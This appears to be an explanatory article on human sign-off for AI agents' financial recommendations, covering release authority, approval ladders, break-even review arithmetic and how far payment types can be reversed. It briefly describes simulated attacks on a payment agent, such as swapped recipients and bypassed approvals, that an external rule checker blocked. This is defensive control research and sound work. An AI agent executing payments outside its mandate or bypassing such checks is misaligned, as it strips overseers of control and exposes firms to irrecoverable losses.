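# Human approval of AI recommendations in financial decisions: reversibility, evidence and authority

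## What it means to release a recommendation

Human approval of AI recommendations is a form of internal control in finance. An AI system proposes a payment, a loan, a trade or an accounting figure, and a person with the right authority must agree before it takes effect. Banks and company finance departments have long required this kind of sign-off for their own staff's proposals. Deciding where to require it has become more urgent because many AI systems can now carry out what they propose. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cites a survey in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. It also reports that more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying systems that take actions, mostly in limited roles and under human oversight.

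The Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting program, is a simple example. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and dates, matches the sender to a supplier on file, suggests a ledger account for each line and writes a draft purchase invoice. A person has to approve the draft before it enters the company's books, and this approval does not itself move any money.

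Suppose the company adds a second agent, which takes approved invoices and proposes payments. On Tuesday morning it proposes to pay a supplier £18,400. The finance manager checks the proposal against the invoice and approves it at ten. The software holds the instruction for the afternoon payment run and sends it to the bank at four. The company can cancel the payment by deleting a line until then, but afterwards it has to ask for the money back. So the proposal became an action at four, six hours after the manager approved it.

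Release is the point at which a recommendation takes effect, because money moves, a contract binds, a figure is published or a customer gets an answer. Approval comes earlier, and in between a supplier's bank details may change, the manager may lose the authority to approve, or a colleague may put a hold on the account. In *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of AI agents when a company switches provider, the controlling software ties the approval to the exact version of the action that the reviewer saw, and it checks authority, approval and holds again immediately before sending. Each permission covers one attempt and then expires. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) uses "release" for a slightly earlier point, when a fully specified proposal receives the authority to execute. The later point is more useful for anyone worried about losses, since a company can still withdraw an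 unused permission.

Release authority is the recognised right to let a given kind of recommendation take effect. A named person, a committee or, within set limits, a system can hold it. An agent with the company's bank credentials has the means to pay anyone, but not necessarily the right. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed control layer for AI in large organisations, separates the two with an approval step. The operation continues if a person approves it and ends if the person refuses. If nobody answers in time, it ends or waits.

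An agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text or scores. A model that only scores loan applicants is not an agent, but it becomes part of one if it is connected to the system that issues loans. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that how far an agent works without its user is a design choice, separate from how capable it is. For example, a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while a crude one whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended.

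Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) conclude in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that a model's inference should not itself confer any authority to act. They built a prototype in which a separate, rule-based program checks each proposed transaction before it can execute, and ran 36 simulated attacks against it, including a swapped recipient, a missing approval and an amount over the limit. When the agent had direct access to the payment system, all 36 attacks got through. Checks in the same software layer that ran the agent stopped 16. The separate program stopped all 36 and let all eight legitimate transactions through. The test used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues point out that a mandatory check should be expected to score perfectly. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real agent would attempt such a payment.

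### How finance divided authority before AI

An AI agent with bank credentials poses much the same problem as a clerk with access to the cheque book, and finance has long had rules for clerks.

Written delegation is the most basic of them. A board cannot review every loan, so it delegates approval in steps. Each step has an approval limit, a value or condition above which the proposal must go to a higher level. A branch manager might lend up to one amount and a regional credit officer up to a larger one, with a committee deciding anything above that. The international principles for bank supervision, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), give clear loan approval limits as an example of proper delegation. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the body that sets standards for bank supervisors, describes the usual mix as one officer's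 signature, two officers' joint authority or a credit committee, depending on the size and nature of the credit. It calls for a record of who contributed to each decision and who made it, and for approval authority to match the expertise of the people who hold it. A limit therefore partly reflects how far the bank trusts an officer's judgement.

Under the maker-checker rule, the person or system that proposes a transaction may not also approve it. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle, and the BIS text lists double signatures and dual control of assets among its forms.

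The same thinking applies to the steps before and after approval. One person proposes the transaction, another approves it, a third records it in the accounts, and a fourth reconciles the accounts by comparing them with an outside record such as the bank statement. A manager who both approves payments and keeps the ledger can pay a friend's company and record the payment as office rent. If that manager also reconciles the accounts, nobody else is likely to notice. The Basel Committee extends the separation to reporting lines. Where a few people at a small bank wire out funds or enter credit limits into the computer, the Committee says they should report to managers who are independent of those who bring in the business and those who approve the credit.

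An AI agent fits most easily into this scheme as a maker, if it has its own identity. Microsoft gives the Payables Agent a separate user account, so the log shows which entries came from the agent. If the agent ran under the finance manager's login, the log would show the manager as both maker and checker, and an auditor could not tell which entries a person had looked at. Gong and colleagues point out that the identifier establishes which actor acted, but a named person and the governing body are still responsible for the mandate.

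### The ladder of AI authority

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Han's *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) uses four levels for finance: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Its examples from lending, trading and anti-money-laundering checks show how the work changes between levels.

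| Level | Lending | Trading | Money-laundering checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve market data | Retrieve evidence |
| Recommend | Recommend terms | Propose trades | Recommend what to do with an alert |
| Act with approval | Issue approved terms | Submit approved orders | Close or escalate the alert |
| Act alone | Approve, deny or price the loan | Execute trades and adapt | Monitor and act |

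A bank can use the same underlying model in lending with different levels of authority. If the model only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision and has to defend it. If it can refuse the loan, the bank must be able to explain and reconstruct what the system did. Han argues that a bank must keep more evidence as it gives the system more authority.

The ladder also shows when release authority passes from a person to the agent. When the system assists or recommends, a person makes the decision and carries it out. When it acts with approval, the agent carries out the action, but a person still decides whether it goes ahead. Only an agent that acts alone holds release authority. The money-laundering column shows that a release need not involve a payment. Closing an alert moves no money, but the bank stops looking into that suspicion, and if the system was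 wrong, there may be no later step that would catch the error.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels of authority, from systems that may only observe to agents that may delegate part of their authority to other agents. Han's four levels do not cover delegation. A bank using several agents on one loan would need to decide whether the agent with authority to issue terms may delegate that authority to another agent.

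The Mills Review divides much the same range into five roles for the person, taken from Feng and colleagues. An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms. A collaborator works alongside the AI to compare savings accounts and refine the search. A consultant answers the AI's questions about preferences while it builds a plan for switching products. An approver signs off an application or transfer that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts within agreed boundaries.

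The two schemes match roughly, with operator and collaborator corresponding to assist, consultant to recommend, approver to act with approval and observer to act alone. The fit is poor for consultant and approver. In Mills's summary, the consultant-level AI recommends and the human decides, as in Han's second level, but the diagram in the same review shows the AI leading and the human only giving guidance. The approver is the more troublesome case. In Feng and colleagues' version, the agent turns to the approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action, and otherwise proceeds alone. Han's "issue approved terms" suggests a sign-off on each loan. A bank could truthfully describe either arrangement as having a human approver, though the number of decisions a person sees would be very different.

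### Approval, exceptions and limits set in advance

Approval of every decision and intervention by exception differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval of every decision, the £18,400 stays where it is until the finance manager agrees. Under intervention by exception, the agent pays by default, and the manager steps in only if something looks wrong or the agent stops and asks. This second arrangement depends on picking out the right exceptions, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may struggle to determine reliably which of its actions are consequential.

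A manager who sets limits in advance decides about a whole class of payments before any of them exists. For example, the manager might allow the agent to pay suppliers on the approved list up to £5,000 each until the end of the quarter. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a similar change expected in consumer finance, from approval at a point in time to mandates that people grant in advance, with limits, and can revoke. The system holds release authority within those limits, and the manager exercises judgement when setting them. If the manager sets them badly, no later approval will catch the error on an individual payment.

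Companies can combine these arrangements. For example, they can let the agent pay invoices up to a limit while staff watch for anomalies, and require approval for anything larger. They can also add a later review to any of these arrangements, but it covers only payments that have already gone out.

Much of the literature uses other names. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define "human in the loop" as active involvement in the system's decisions, recommended for medium and high risks, and "human on the loop" as monitoring with intervention when needed, reserved for low risks. "Human in command" means that people keep ultimate authority over the system. These categories are less distinct than the definitions suggest, since the paper's example of a human in command, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions, could just as well illustrate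 a human in the loop. Another law firm's note, TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says that firms will need to go beyond saying a person is "in the loop" and specify what that person is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how the firm records a challenge.

All of these arrangements concern individual recommendations or classes of them. Approving an AI system for use is a separate decision. Before a bank uses a credit model with customers, specialists test whether it is fit for that kind of work. Their approval covers how the model performs across many cases, not whether a particular applicant should get a loan. Gong and colleagues separate the two decisions because a well-tested model can still propose a payment outside its mandate, and a poor model can propose bad payments that break no rule.

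Approval of the system also goes out of date. In a credit experiment, Han found that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to turn a refusal into an acceptance. An auditor with only the new version could not have reproduced the refusal. Han therefore wants organisations to renew an agent's authority whenever the models, the way they work together or the retained evidence change materially, which demands more than approving a product once at purchase.

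Even a sound, recently tested system will produce some recommendations that deserve a person's attention and many that don't. Mills expects firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where an action is high-value or material to a customer. Four properties of a recommendation bear on that choice. The first is size, the amount of money or the part of a published figure that a mistake would affect. The second is dependence on judgement, which means that nobody can check the recommendation against a record or rule when it is released. People can check an invoice total this way, but not a forecast of loan losses. The third is outside reliance, which means that investors, lenders or customers will act on what the organisation releases because they trust it. The fourth is irreversibility, the extent to which the organisation cannot undo the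 recommendation's effects, or can undo them only slowly, partially or at great cost.

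## Why irreversible decisions need stronger evidence

A company that can recover mistaken payments can tolerate a fair number of them. If it can't recover them, even a very accurate AI system may be too unreliable to make payments without human review. The company can use simple arithmetic to work out how accurate the system has to be and when it is worth paying a person to review payments.

### The release threshold

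Suppose an agent proposes to pay a supplier $1,000,000. Paying today earns the company a 0.2% discount, so it gains $2,000 if the payment is right. If the payment is wrong, for instance because a fraudster has altered the bank details on the invoice, the company loses the whole million. Write G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the probability that the payment is right. Releasing the payment is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Holding it back is worth nothing, at least for now. So the company should release only if

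p ≥ L / (L + G)

Here that is 1,000,000 / 1,002,000, or about 99.8%. One wrong payment wipes out the discounts on 500 right ones.

Now suppose the company expects to recover a share r of the loss and spends c on bank fees and staff time to do so. Its effective loss is (1 − r)L + c, which replaces L in the formula. With r = 0.99 and c = $500, the effective loss is $10,500 and the threshold falls to 10,500 / 12,500, or 84%. An agent that is right 95% of the time would earn the company about $1,375 per payment on these terms, but would lose about $48,100 per payment if none of the money were recoverable.

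The recoverable share is an average that depends on the payment method and how soon someone notices the mistake. An r of 0.99 might mean that the company always recovers $990,000 of $1,000,000, or that it recovers everything 99 times in 100 and nothing the other time. The threshold is the same in both cases because the formula weights every dollar equally. If losing $1,000,000 would bankrupt the company, it should set a higher threshold in the all-or-nothing case.

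Doctors use the same algebra to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives one version of the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which is L / (L + G) with top and bottom divided by L. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same kind of threshold to test questions for AI models. Under the instructions, the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is nine points at t = 0.9. In the payment example, a mistake costs 500 times the gain, which corresponds to a t of 99.8%.

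The evidence is mixed on whether a company can get its agent to hold back doubtful payments by telling it about the 500-to-1 penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models facing hard exam questions kept answering at penalties of ten and above, when they would have scored better by abstaining. Telling them to take their own uncertainty into account made almost no difference, but scores improved when the researchers supplied the optimal decision rule as a scaffold around the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected value in separate steps. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for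 Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reported the first successful training of a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. Until that kind of training is common and has been tested on payments, a company is safer applying the threshold in a separate program, as it would an approval limit.

That program still needs a believable value for p, and models tend to overstate their confidence. A track record is better evidence, but showing that p meets a high threshold takes a long one. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the standard formula for a run of cases without errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than η, the run must contain at least log(0.05) / log(1 − η) cases. That means 1,500 error-free payments for the irrecoverable payment, where η is about 0.2%, and 18 for the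 recoverable one, where η is 16%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and Lonkar warns that invoices built on one supplier's template are not. A record of 1,500 error-free payments to six suppliers is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent cases would be.

### When a review pays for itself

A company whose agent falls short of the threshold can pay someone to check. The check prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it is worth its cost when

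error rate × share of errors caught × effective loss > cost of review

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's payments are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and each review costs $50 in staff time.

| | Nothing recoverable | 99% recoverable, $500 to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Effective loss | $1,000,000 | $10,500 |
| Average loss from errors, no review | $5,000 | $52.50 |
| Average loss the review prevents | $3,000 | $31.50 |
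| Net benefit after paying the reviewer | $2,950 | −$18.50 |
| Error rate at which review breaks even | about 1 in 12,000 | about 1 in 126 |

The agent, the reviewer and the amount are the same in both columns, and only the irrecoverable payment is worth reviewing. But the result for the recoverable payment is sensitive to small changes in r. If r is 0.98 instead of 0.99, the effective loss rises to $20,500 and the review prevents $61.50 of losses on average, enough to cover its cost. In a case like this, a company that exempts payments from review because they are "reversible" needs to know r to within about a percentage point.

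Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for fields that software reads from financial documents. Review is worthwhile if the probability that the field is correct is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. With the numbers above, the cut-off is 99.8% for the irrecoverable payment and 99.3% for the recoverable one. The agent is right 99.5% of the time, so review is worthwhile only for the irrecoverable payment. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, since the losses, review costs and reviewers differ.

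The $3,000 saving is measured against releasing the payment unchecked, which would lose the company an average of $3,010 per proposal. With the review, the average loss is $60, including the reviewer's $50. Refusing every proposal would cost nothing, so it is still the better option. Of every 1,000 proposals, five are wrong and the reviewer stops three, leaving two wrong payments among the 997 released. That error rate of about 0.2% is almost exactly the maximum that the release threshold allows for an irrecoverable payment. To do better than refusing every proposal, the company would need a reviewer who catches slightly more than 61% of errors, a slightly better agent, or a further check that finds mistakes the first reviewer missed.

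The formula also leaves out some costs, such as the discounts lost when reviewers reject correct payments. Lonkar recommends measuring how often this happens. If reviewers reject 1% of correct payments, the company loses about $20 in discounts per proposal, which is small next to $3,000 but would make the recoverable case worse.

Reviewing one draft also delays the reviewer's other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model of this delay in which the busier the reviewer is, the higher the error risk has to be before a review is worthwhile. If delay raised the true cost of a review from $50 to $200, the break-even error rate for the recoverable payment would rise from 0.8% to 3.2%, but for the irrecoverable payment it would still be only one in 3,000. A finance team with too little time should therefore drop the checks on recoverable payments first.

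One reason to keep some reviews of recoverable payments is that unreviewed errors can lead to more errors. For example, an agent that saves a wrong account number may use it again next month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing a portion can be cheapest even when the harm per action is low. In one worked case, with harm at about a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model treats a reviewed action as harmless, which overstates how well review works. Under that assumption, the recoverable payment would be worth reviewing every time, because its expected harm of $52.50 exceeds the $50 review cost. Reviewing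 it costs more than it saves only because the reviewer misses 40% of the errors.

### The value of waiting

Besides releasing or refusing the payment, the company can often wait until it knows more, which strengthens the case for caution.

Irreversible decisions need stronger evidence because they remove the chance to act on what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness area that someone wants to develop. If the owner leaves it alone this year, development is still possible next year, but nobody can turn a built-up area back into wilderness. As long as people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out, even for someone with no dislike of risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered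 plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and similarly found that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the same idea into a general theory of when companies should invest in equipment, staff and products. Siddiqui's lecture notes on energy finance, *TIØ 1* (2011), illustrate it with a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the company gives up a year of sales. A manager who looked only at the $600 would build now,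 and would regret it if the price fell.

The same two-day comparison applies to the million-dollar payment. Suppose the agent is now right 99.9% of the time, and the company can't recover any of the money if the bank details are wrong. Paying today is worth 0.999 × $2,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $998 on average. If the company waits until tomorrow, it loses $300 of the discount, but the finance team can phone the supplier on a number it already had and find out for certain whether the details are right. Waiting, and paying only if they are, is worth 0.999 × $2,000 − $300, or $1,698 on average. The company should therefore wait, even though the agent's accuracy is already well above the threshold for releasing the payment.

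*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, working paper 1980, journal article 1983) gives a rule for this choice. Under it, a company should commit now only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from committing, which is the probability that news will show the commitment to be a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. For the payment, delay costs $300 and the expected loss is 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $1,000, so the company should wait. If the money were 99% recoverable, the expected loss would be $10.50 and the company should pay today. Being able to make the phone call first raises the confidence needed to pay the irrecoverable million today from 99.8% to 99.97%.

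This is close to the rule for reviews, since the average loss prevented is again the error rate times the share of errors caught times the effective loss. If the phone call exposed only 60% of wrong payments, waiting would prevent an average loss of $600 instead of $1,000. A review takes up staff time, a wait loses the company discounts, and many approvals do both.

Bernanke also shows that only the possibility of bad news makes waiting worthwhile. The chance that the supplier will turn out to offer a bigger discount is no reason to delay the payment, because the company would pay in that case anyway.

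*Metis AI* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from this literature, arguing that AI systems built to maximise expected value have a structural bias towards irreversible action, and that optimisation is the wrong approach when the potential loss from an error is unbounded. The claim about bias is right for a system that compares only "pay" with "don't pay". But Bernanke's investor also maximises expected return, and still waits, because waiting is one of the options. Adding "hold and check" to a payment agent's options would therefore address the bias. The argument about unbounded losses is barely relevant to a single payment, because the direct loss cannot exceed the amount sent.

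An agent that carries out a task in several steps should also ask for help at the right step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over to a person is most useful before the agent has committed to anything, and may be less useful as side effects accumulate. If an agent raises a doubt about the bank details only after sending the money, its uncertainty estimate may be accurate, but it comes too late to stop the payment.

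The irreversibility effect holds reliably for an all-or-nothing choice such as a payment, but less reliably when a company can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### One-way and two-way doors

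Jeff Bezos made a simpler version of this argument in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015. He called irreversible or nearly irreversible decisions one-way doors, and said people should make them slowly, after wide consultation. Most decisions, he wrote, are reversible two-way doors, which people with good judgement, or small groups of them, should make quickly. Bezos was mainly worried about large companies that use the slow process for everything, and so become slow and fail to experiment. In a footnote, he suggested that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors go extinct before they get large, so people see few of them.

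In the second column of the table above, a $50 review prevents $31.50 of losses, which is an example of Bezos's complaint. But the two doors are only a rough guide to payments. A later Amazon letter describes a two-way door as a decision with few or no ramifications if it goes wrong. A million-dollar payment that is 99% recoverable would probably count as one, though reversing it costs $10,500. Reversing a $100 million payment on the same terms would cost $1,000,500, slightly more than losing the original million outright. Large payments can therefore need a one-way-door process even when the company expects to recover nearly all the money.

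### When waiting is useless or dangerous

Waiting has value only if someone will learn something. Bernanke says that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision to invest. If the million-dollar payment sits overnight in an approver's inbox and nobody phones the supplier, the company gives up $300 and learns nothing, so its expected gain falls from $998 to $698. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier research warning that a decision made in stages is not automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the downside and a real decision still to make, which an approver does not have if they are not free in practice to refuse.

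Holding a payment is justified only if the company can learn something while it waits, which rules out many approval queues. The company can attach a question to every hold, such as "has the supplier confirmed this account?", and end the hold when it has the answer. It can also pay to get an answer sooner, for instance by sending a one-dollar test payment and asking the supplier to confirm its arrival. If no further information is available at a reasonable cost, the company should stop waiting and apply the basic threshold. It should then send a payment with a 99.9% chance of being right today and reject one with a 99.5% chance, because another day in the queue won't improve the odds.

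A more serious objection is that delay can itself be irreversible. Suppose a bank's system recommends blocking a customer's outgoing transfer because it suspects fraud. If a person must approve the block, the money may be gone before anyone reads the request. Requiring approval for every action looks cautious, but in this case it leads to the irreversible outcome. Or suppose a broker demands $1,000,000 in extra collateral by noon and may otherwise sell the company's investments at a bad price, for a loss of $60,000. Collateral sent by mistake stays in the company's own account at the broker, so assume the same terms as before, with 99% recoverable. A review would prevent an average loss of $31.50, but even a 1% risk of missing the deadline would cost $600 on average.

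Institutions should work out which action is harder to undo, including doing nothing, and require stronger evidence for that one. A bank can let its system place a temporary hold on a transfer at once and leave a person to decide whether to lift the hold or refuse the transfer for good. Similarly, a company can authorise collateral payments to its own broker in advance, up to a limit. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. When the expected gain from new information is at least as large as the cost of delay, decision-makers should deal now with the options that are about to expire and leave the others open.

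Liu and colleagues tested a rule that defers any decision that can still be made later. One test was on cash management, where forecasts of a company's needs improve during the day while the windows for making transfers close. In a simulated network of five accounts, software that learned by trial and error did better when, early in the day, it could make only the transfers that were about to expire. Choosing transfers at random also worked better under that restriction. A conventional optimiser did best of all and picked the same transfers with or without the rule, so the rule seems mainly to keep weaker decision-makers from committing too early. In a separate experiment on ordering stock, the researchers added a surcharge for late orders. As the surcharge rose, a policy of always deferring went from better than the unrestricted policy to worse.

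Fraudsters also know that delay can be expensive, and they often invent a deadline. If the only evidence that a payment is urgent comes from the message requesting it, the company needs to check the deadline as well as the bank details. The broker's noon deadline deserves more weight because the company can confirm it from its own positions and its contract, and the money goes to an account the company already uses.

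The last objection is that refusing is also a decision. The release threshold assumed that holding the payment back costs nothing. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic medical model by Pauker and Kassirer, which avoids this assumption by giving a value to each of four outcomes: treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, not treating a sick one and not treating a healthy one. A company can do the same for payments. If refusing a correct payment costs F, in late fees or stopped deliveries, the threshold becomes

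p ≥ L / (L + G + F)

Suppose the unpaid supplier would stop shipping parts, at a cost of $50,000. The threshold for the irrecoverable million then falls from 99.8% to about 95%. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time meets that threshold without a review, although at these stakes the review is still well worth its $50. The objection therefore changes the threshold, sometimes by a lot, but irreversibility still raises it. If the stoppage still cost $50,000 but 99% of the money were recoverable, the threshold would be only about 17%, so the company should pay even a rather doubtful invoice and sort it out afterwards.

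F is hard to estimate when someone other than the decision-maker bears the loss. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage loses some interest and can lend to another customer the next day, but the applicant may lose the house to another buyer. If the bank enters only its own losses in the formula, the refusal will look cheap and easy to reverse.

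## Which financial actions can be undone

A company that expects to recover 99% of a mistaken payment needs a basis for that figure. The amount it recovers depends on how long it has to act, how likely it is to notice the mistake in that time, whose consent it needs, what the attempt costs, and whether others have already acted on the payment, for instance by spending the money.

### Estimating the recoverable share

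A rough estimate of the recoverable share is

r = d × s × a

Here d is the chance that the company notices the mistake in time, s is the share of the money still within reach when it does, and a is the chance that whoever controls the money returns it, willingly or under a court order. The time allowed affects both d and s, since a long deadline helps little if the money is out of reach after an hour. The effective loss also includes c, the cost of recovery.

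Suppose the company wires $1,000,000 by mistake. It might have paid a regular supplier's invoice twice, or a fraudster might have altered the bank details. The percentages below are illustrative.

| | Known supplier, paid twice | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Time that matters | Weeks, until the supplier's next statement | Hours, until the money moves on |
| Noticed in time (d) | 98% | 30% |
| Still within reach (s) | 99% | 25% |
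| Returned (a) | 97% | 80% |
| Recoverable share (r) | 94% | 6% |
| Cost of recovery (c) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Effective loss | about $59,400 | $945,000 |

The two payments use the same system under the same law, but the effective loss is about 16 times as large when the money goes to a fraudster. A company therefore needs a separate r for each kind of wire error, weighted by how often the agent makes it. If nine in ten wrong payments are duplicates and one in ten goes to a fraudster, the average r is about 85%, and the frauds account for nearly two-thirds of the unrecovered money.

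Even with the friendly supplier, r falls well short of 99%, which would require d, s and a to each be about 99.7%. The fraud case has more room for improvement, because acting faster raises both d and s. If the finance team phoned the supplier within an hour of every payment, d might rise to 90% and s to 70%, which would bring r to about 50%.

### Ledger entries, cards and bank transfers

Draft accounting entries are the easiest to undo, since anyone with access can delete them. Once an entry is in the books, accountants normally leave it there and post a second one that cancels it, so that the record shows both. No one outside the company has to agree to this, at least until the figure reaches a tax return or a lender. But someone has to notice the error first. If an agent books a repair as new equipment, the entry may go uncorrected until the auditors arrive, even though it could have been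 reversed at any time.

Card payments have the longest deadlines. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank reclaims the money from the merchant, who can contest the claim. Adyen, a payment processor, gives a general limit of 120 days, which can stretch to 540 for things like travel and pre-orders. According to a 2021 Visa notice, when a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering, the 120 days run from the date the customer expected the goods, up to 540 days after the transaction. The notice shortened the period for third-party gift cards without an expiry date to 120 days from the transaction. But a chargeback needs a recognised ground, such as goods that never came. If an agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 and the merchant delivers all 500, the company will probably depend on the merchant's returns policy.

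US companies pay many suppliers and most employees through the ACH network, which handles bank transfers in batches. Nacha, the body that writes the network's rules, allows a sender to reverse a payment if the reversal reaches the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* limits reversals to duplicates, wrong recipients, wrong amounts, certain wrong dates and some payroll cases. A company can't reverse a payment simply because it regrets making it. If it tries, the recipient's bank can return the reversal within two banking days for a business account or 60 calendar days for a consumer account. A reversal also fails if the recipient has emptied the account.

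After that, the sender has to ask for the money back. Under the changes described in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the sender's bank may request a return for any reason, but it must cover the recipient's bank against any resulting claim. The recipient's bank may refuse, and since April 2025 its only duty has been to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days. Even without a request, if its own checks flag an incoming payment as suspicious, it may delay making the money available or return it within two banking days. If a company's agent has paid a fraudster, the recipient bank's fraud checks may therefore matter more than the company's right to ask for a return.

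Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant transfers, gives the sender no general right of reversal. If someone types the wrong account number, the law requires the bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but not to refund it. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that when a fraudster tricks a consumer into paying, the sending bank must in most cases reimburse the consumer up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A consumer who loses £50,000 could therefore recover nearly all of it, but one who loses £200,000 can count on only 42.5%. The scheme also covers very small businesses and small charities, but not larger companies.

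Since October 2024, UK law has also allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it investigates. This can prevent the loss, but once the bank releases the payment, the customer has to ask for a refund.

### Payments that are final once sent

Banks use Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, for large and urgent transfers. The Federal Reserve describes these transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". New York's wire-transfer law (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025) gives the sender a right to cancel only if the cancellation request reaches the bank in time for it to act before accepting the order. After acceptance, the bank must agree to the cancellation, unless the payment system's rules provide otherwise.

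If the recipient's bank has accepted a payment that the sender authorised, even an agreed cancellation works only for certain mistakes: a duplicate payment, a recipient with no right to the money, or too large an amount. The bank can then reclaim the money from its customer only as far as the general law on mistaken payments allows. By default, the sender also owes the bank its losses and expenses from the attempt, including reasonable lawyers' fees, whether or not the cancellation works, and these amounts belong in c.

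A payment can be final between the banks even if the recipient has no right to keep the money. The federal rules for Fedwire, published in the eCFR, fix the moment of payment, but the Federal Reserve Banks do not waive their own claims under the law of mistake and restitution. Other senders, such as companies, can still sue to recover a final payment under the general law on mistaken payments. In New York, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the recipient must normally return the money unless they have relied on the payment so heavily that returning it would be unjust.

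FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, runs day and night, and the Richmond Fed describes its payments as also final and irrevocable. But a sending bank can formally ask for money back. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), it should do so within 60 days, though this guideline doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The receiving bank should answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. It can return all the money, part of it or none. An agent could send a wrong payment at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the company might not get an answer until midnight on Monday, giving a fraudster nearly two days to move the money.

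A confirmed transfer on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's is harder still to undo, because there is no bank to ask. Only the person with the recipient's private key can send the money back. The issuers of some stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze tokens at a given address, so r is not always zero. A company should still treat r as zero for a transfer to an unknown address.

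### Trades, refusals and published figures

US stock exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades, but a broker generally has to ask within 30 minutes, and the trade price must have been far from the market price. If an AI agent buys 100,000 shares instead of 10,000 at the market price, the exchange won't cancel the trade, and the company has to sell the extra 90,000. If it paid $50 a share and sells them for 0.5% less, it loses $22,500. If the price has dropped 5% by the time someone notices the mistake, it loses $225,000. The company can sell without anyone's permission, so nearly all the risk comes from the delay in noticing.

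A lender can withdraw a credit refusal in minutes but may never find out that the refusal was wrong. Missed payments eventually reveal a bad loan, but the lender has no repayment record to show that a refused applicant would have repaid. So d is low unless the applicant complains or the lender rechecks a sample of refusals. In the UK, people can generally ask for a human review when a significant decision about them was fully automated, so it is largely up to the applicant to notice the error. Even a successful review may come too late for the purchase that the loan was meant to fund.

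A company can correct its published accounts. If a US-listed company concludes that its old figures are unreliable, it must generally say so within four business days. Investors may have traded on those figures by then, and the correction doesn't reverse their trades.

### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

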